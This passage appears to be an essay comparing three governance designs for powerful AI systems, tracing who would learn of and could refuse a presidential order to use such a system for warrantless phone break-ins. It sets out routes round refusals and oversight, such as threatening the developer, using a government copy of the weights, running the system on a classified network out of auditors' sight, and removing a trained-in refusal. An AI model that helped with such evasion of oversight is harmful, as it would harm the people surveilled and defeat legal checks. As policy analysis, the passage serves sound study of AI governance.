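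Under the structure of 1943, a president who wanted to use the system to break into people's phones would tell the war secretary, who would tell the general in charge. The general would send the laboratory's director a list of phone numbers without names, and two operators would run the system. The president, the secretary and the general would know who the targets were, while the director and the operators would know only that the system was breaking into phones. The committee above the general would depend on him for most of its information, and the congressional leaders would know only that the project existed.

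The secretary and the general could refuse, although the president could replace them. The director and the operators could refuse too, but compartmentalization would keep them from learning their best reason to. An operator who guessed the truth could resign, as Rotblat did, but could not legally tell anyone why. This order needs only six people, including the president, whereas Groves needed tens of thousands of workers to make a bomb.

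Now suppose the companies have merged and work under a defence contract. A Senate-confirmed official sends the order to the merged company, where the chief executive, some lawyers and the technical team see it. The company asks why it has received no warrant. If it refused, its refusal would be more effective than Anthropic's, because the government would have no other AI company to turn to, whereas the Pentagon had eight.

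That would also give the government a much stronger reason to overcome the company's resistance. It could threaten the executives' jobs or the company's funding, and a company with one main customer might give in. If the contract had given the government its own copy of the weights, officials could run the system themselves without telling the company. A congressional committee that received reports twice a year might not hear of the order until after the election.

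In the third design, several companies compete, and the law requires outside auditors to check how customers use the most capable systems. The auditors must report suspected crimes to a regulator and a committee of Congress. This goes much further than the White House accord, under which auditors report to the companies' own boards.

An intelligence agency takes the order to one company, which refuses, and then to another, which accepts. The order can succeed even when there are several companies, because the president needs only one of them to agree. But the first company's lawyers know about the request, and so do the second company's staff and auditor. Another developer might also sell a system good enough to detect the break-ins and warn the people whose phones were under attack. The weak point is that the agency would run the system on a classified network, where the auditor would see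 nothing unless the law provided a security clearance and a right of access.

| Design | Who learns of the order | Who can refuse | How the president could get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 structure | Three people in full, three in part | The secretary and the general, and in theory the director and operators | Replace them |
| Merged companies under contract | An official, the chief executive, lawyers and the technical team | The official and the company | Threaten the company, or use a government copy of the weights |
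| Several companies with auditors | Staff at two companies and an auditor, then a regulator and Congress | Each company | Find one that agrees, and run the system on a classified network |

The proposed safeguards would improve the 1943 structure, but some would help much more than others against an order to connect the system to the phone network. Confirming the director would make no difference, because the Senate would have voted long before the order. The technical board might learn of the plan, since it approves wider access, but it could object only on safety grounds. The right of staff to halt a training run would not apply, because the training would be over. An operator could complain to an inspector, but the inspector might be removed before he could investigate.

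A keyholder appointed by Congress could block an order to search phones without a warrant before the system searched any. The system could also refuse the order if its developers had trained it to reject warrantless searches. Under the Manhattan Project's 1943 structure, the general in charge would also direct the training and could have that refusal removed. If several companies were building such systems instead, the president would have to find one willing to remove it, and that company's auditor would have a duty to report the change.
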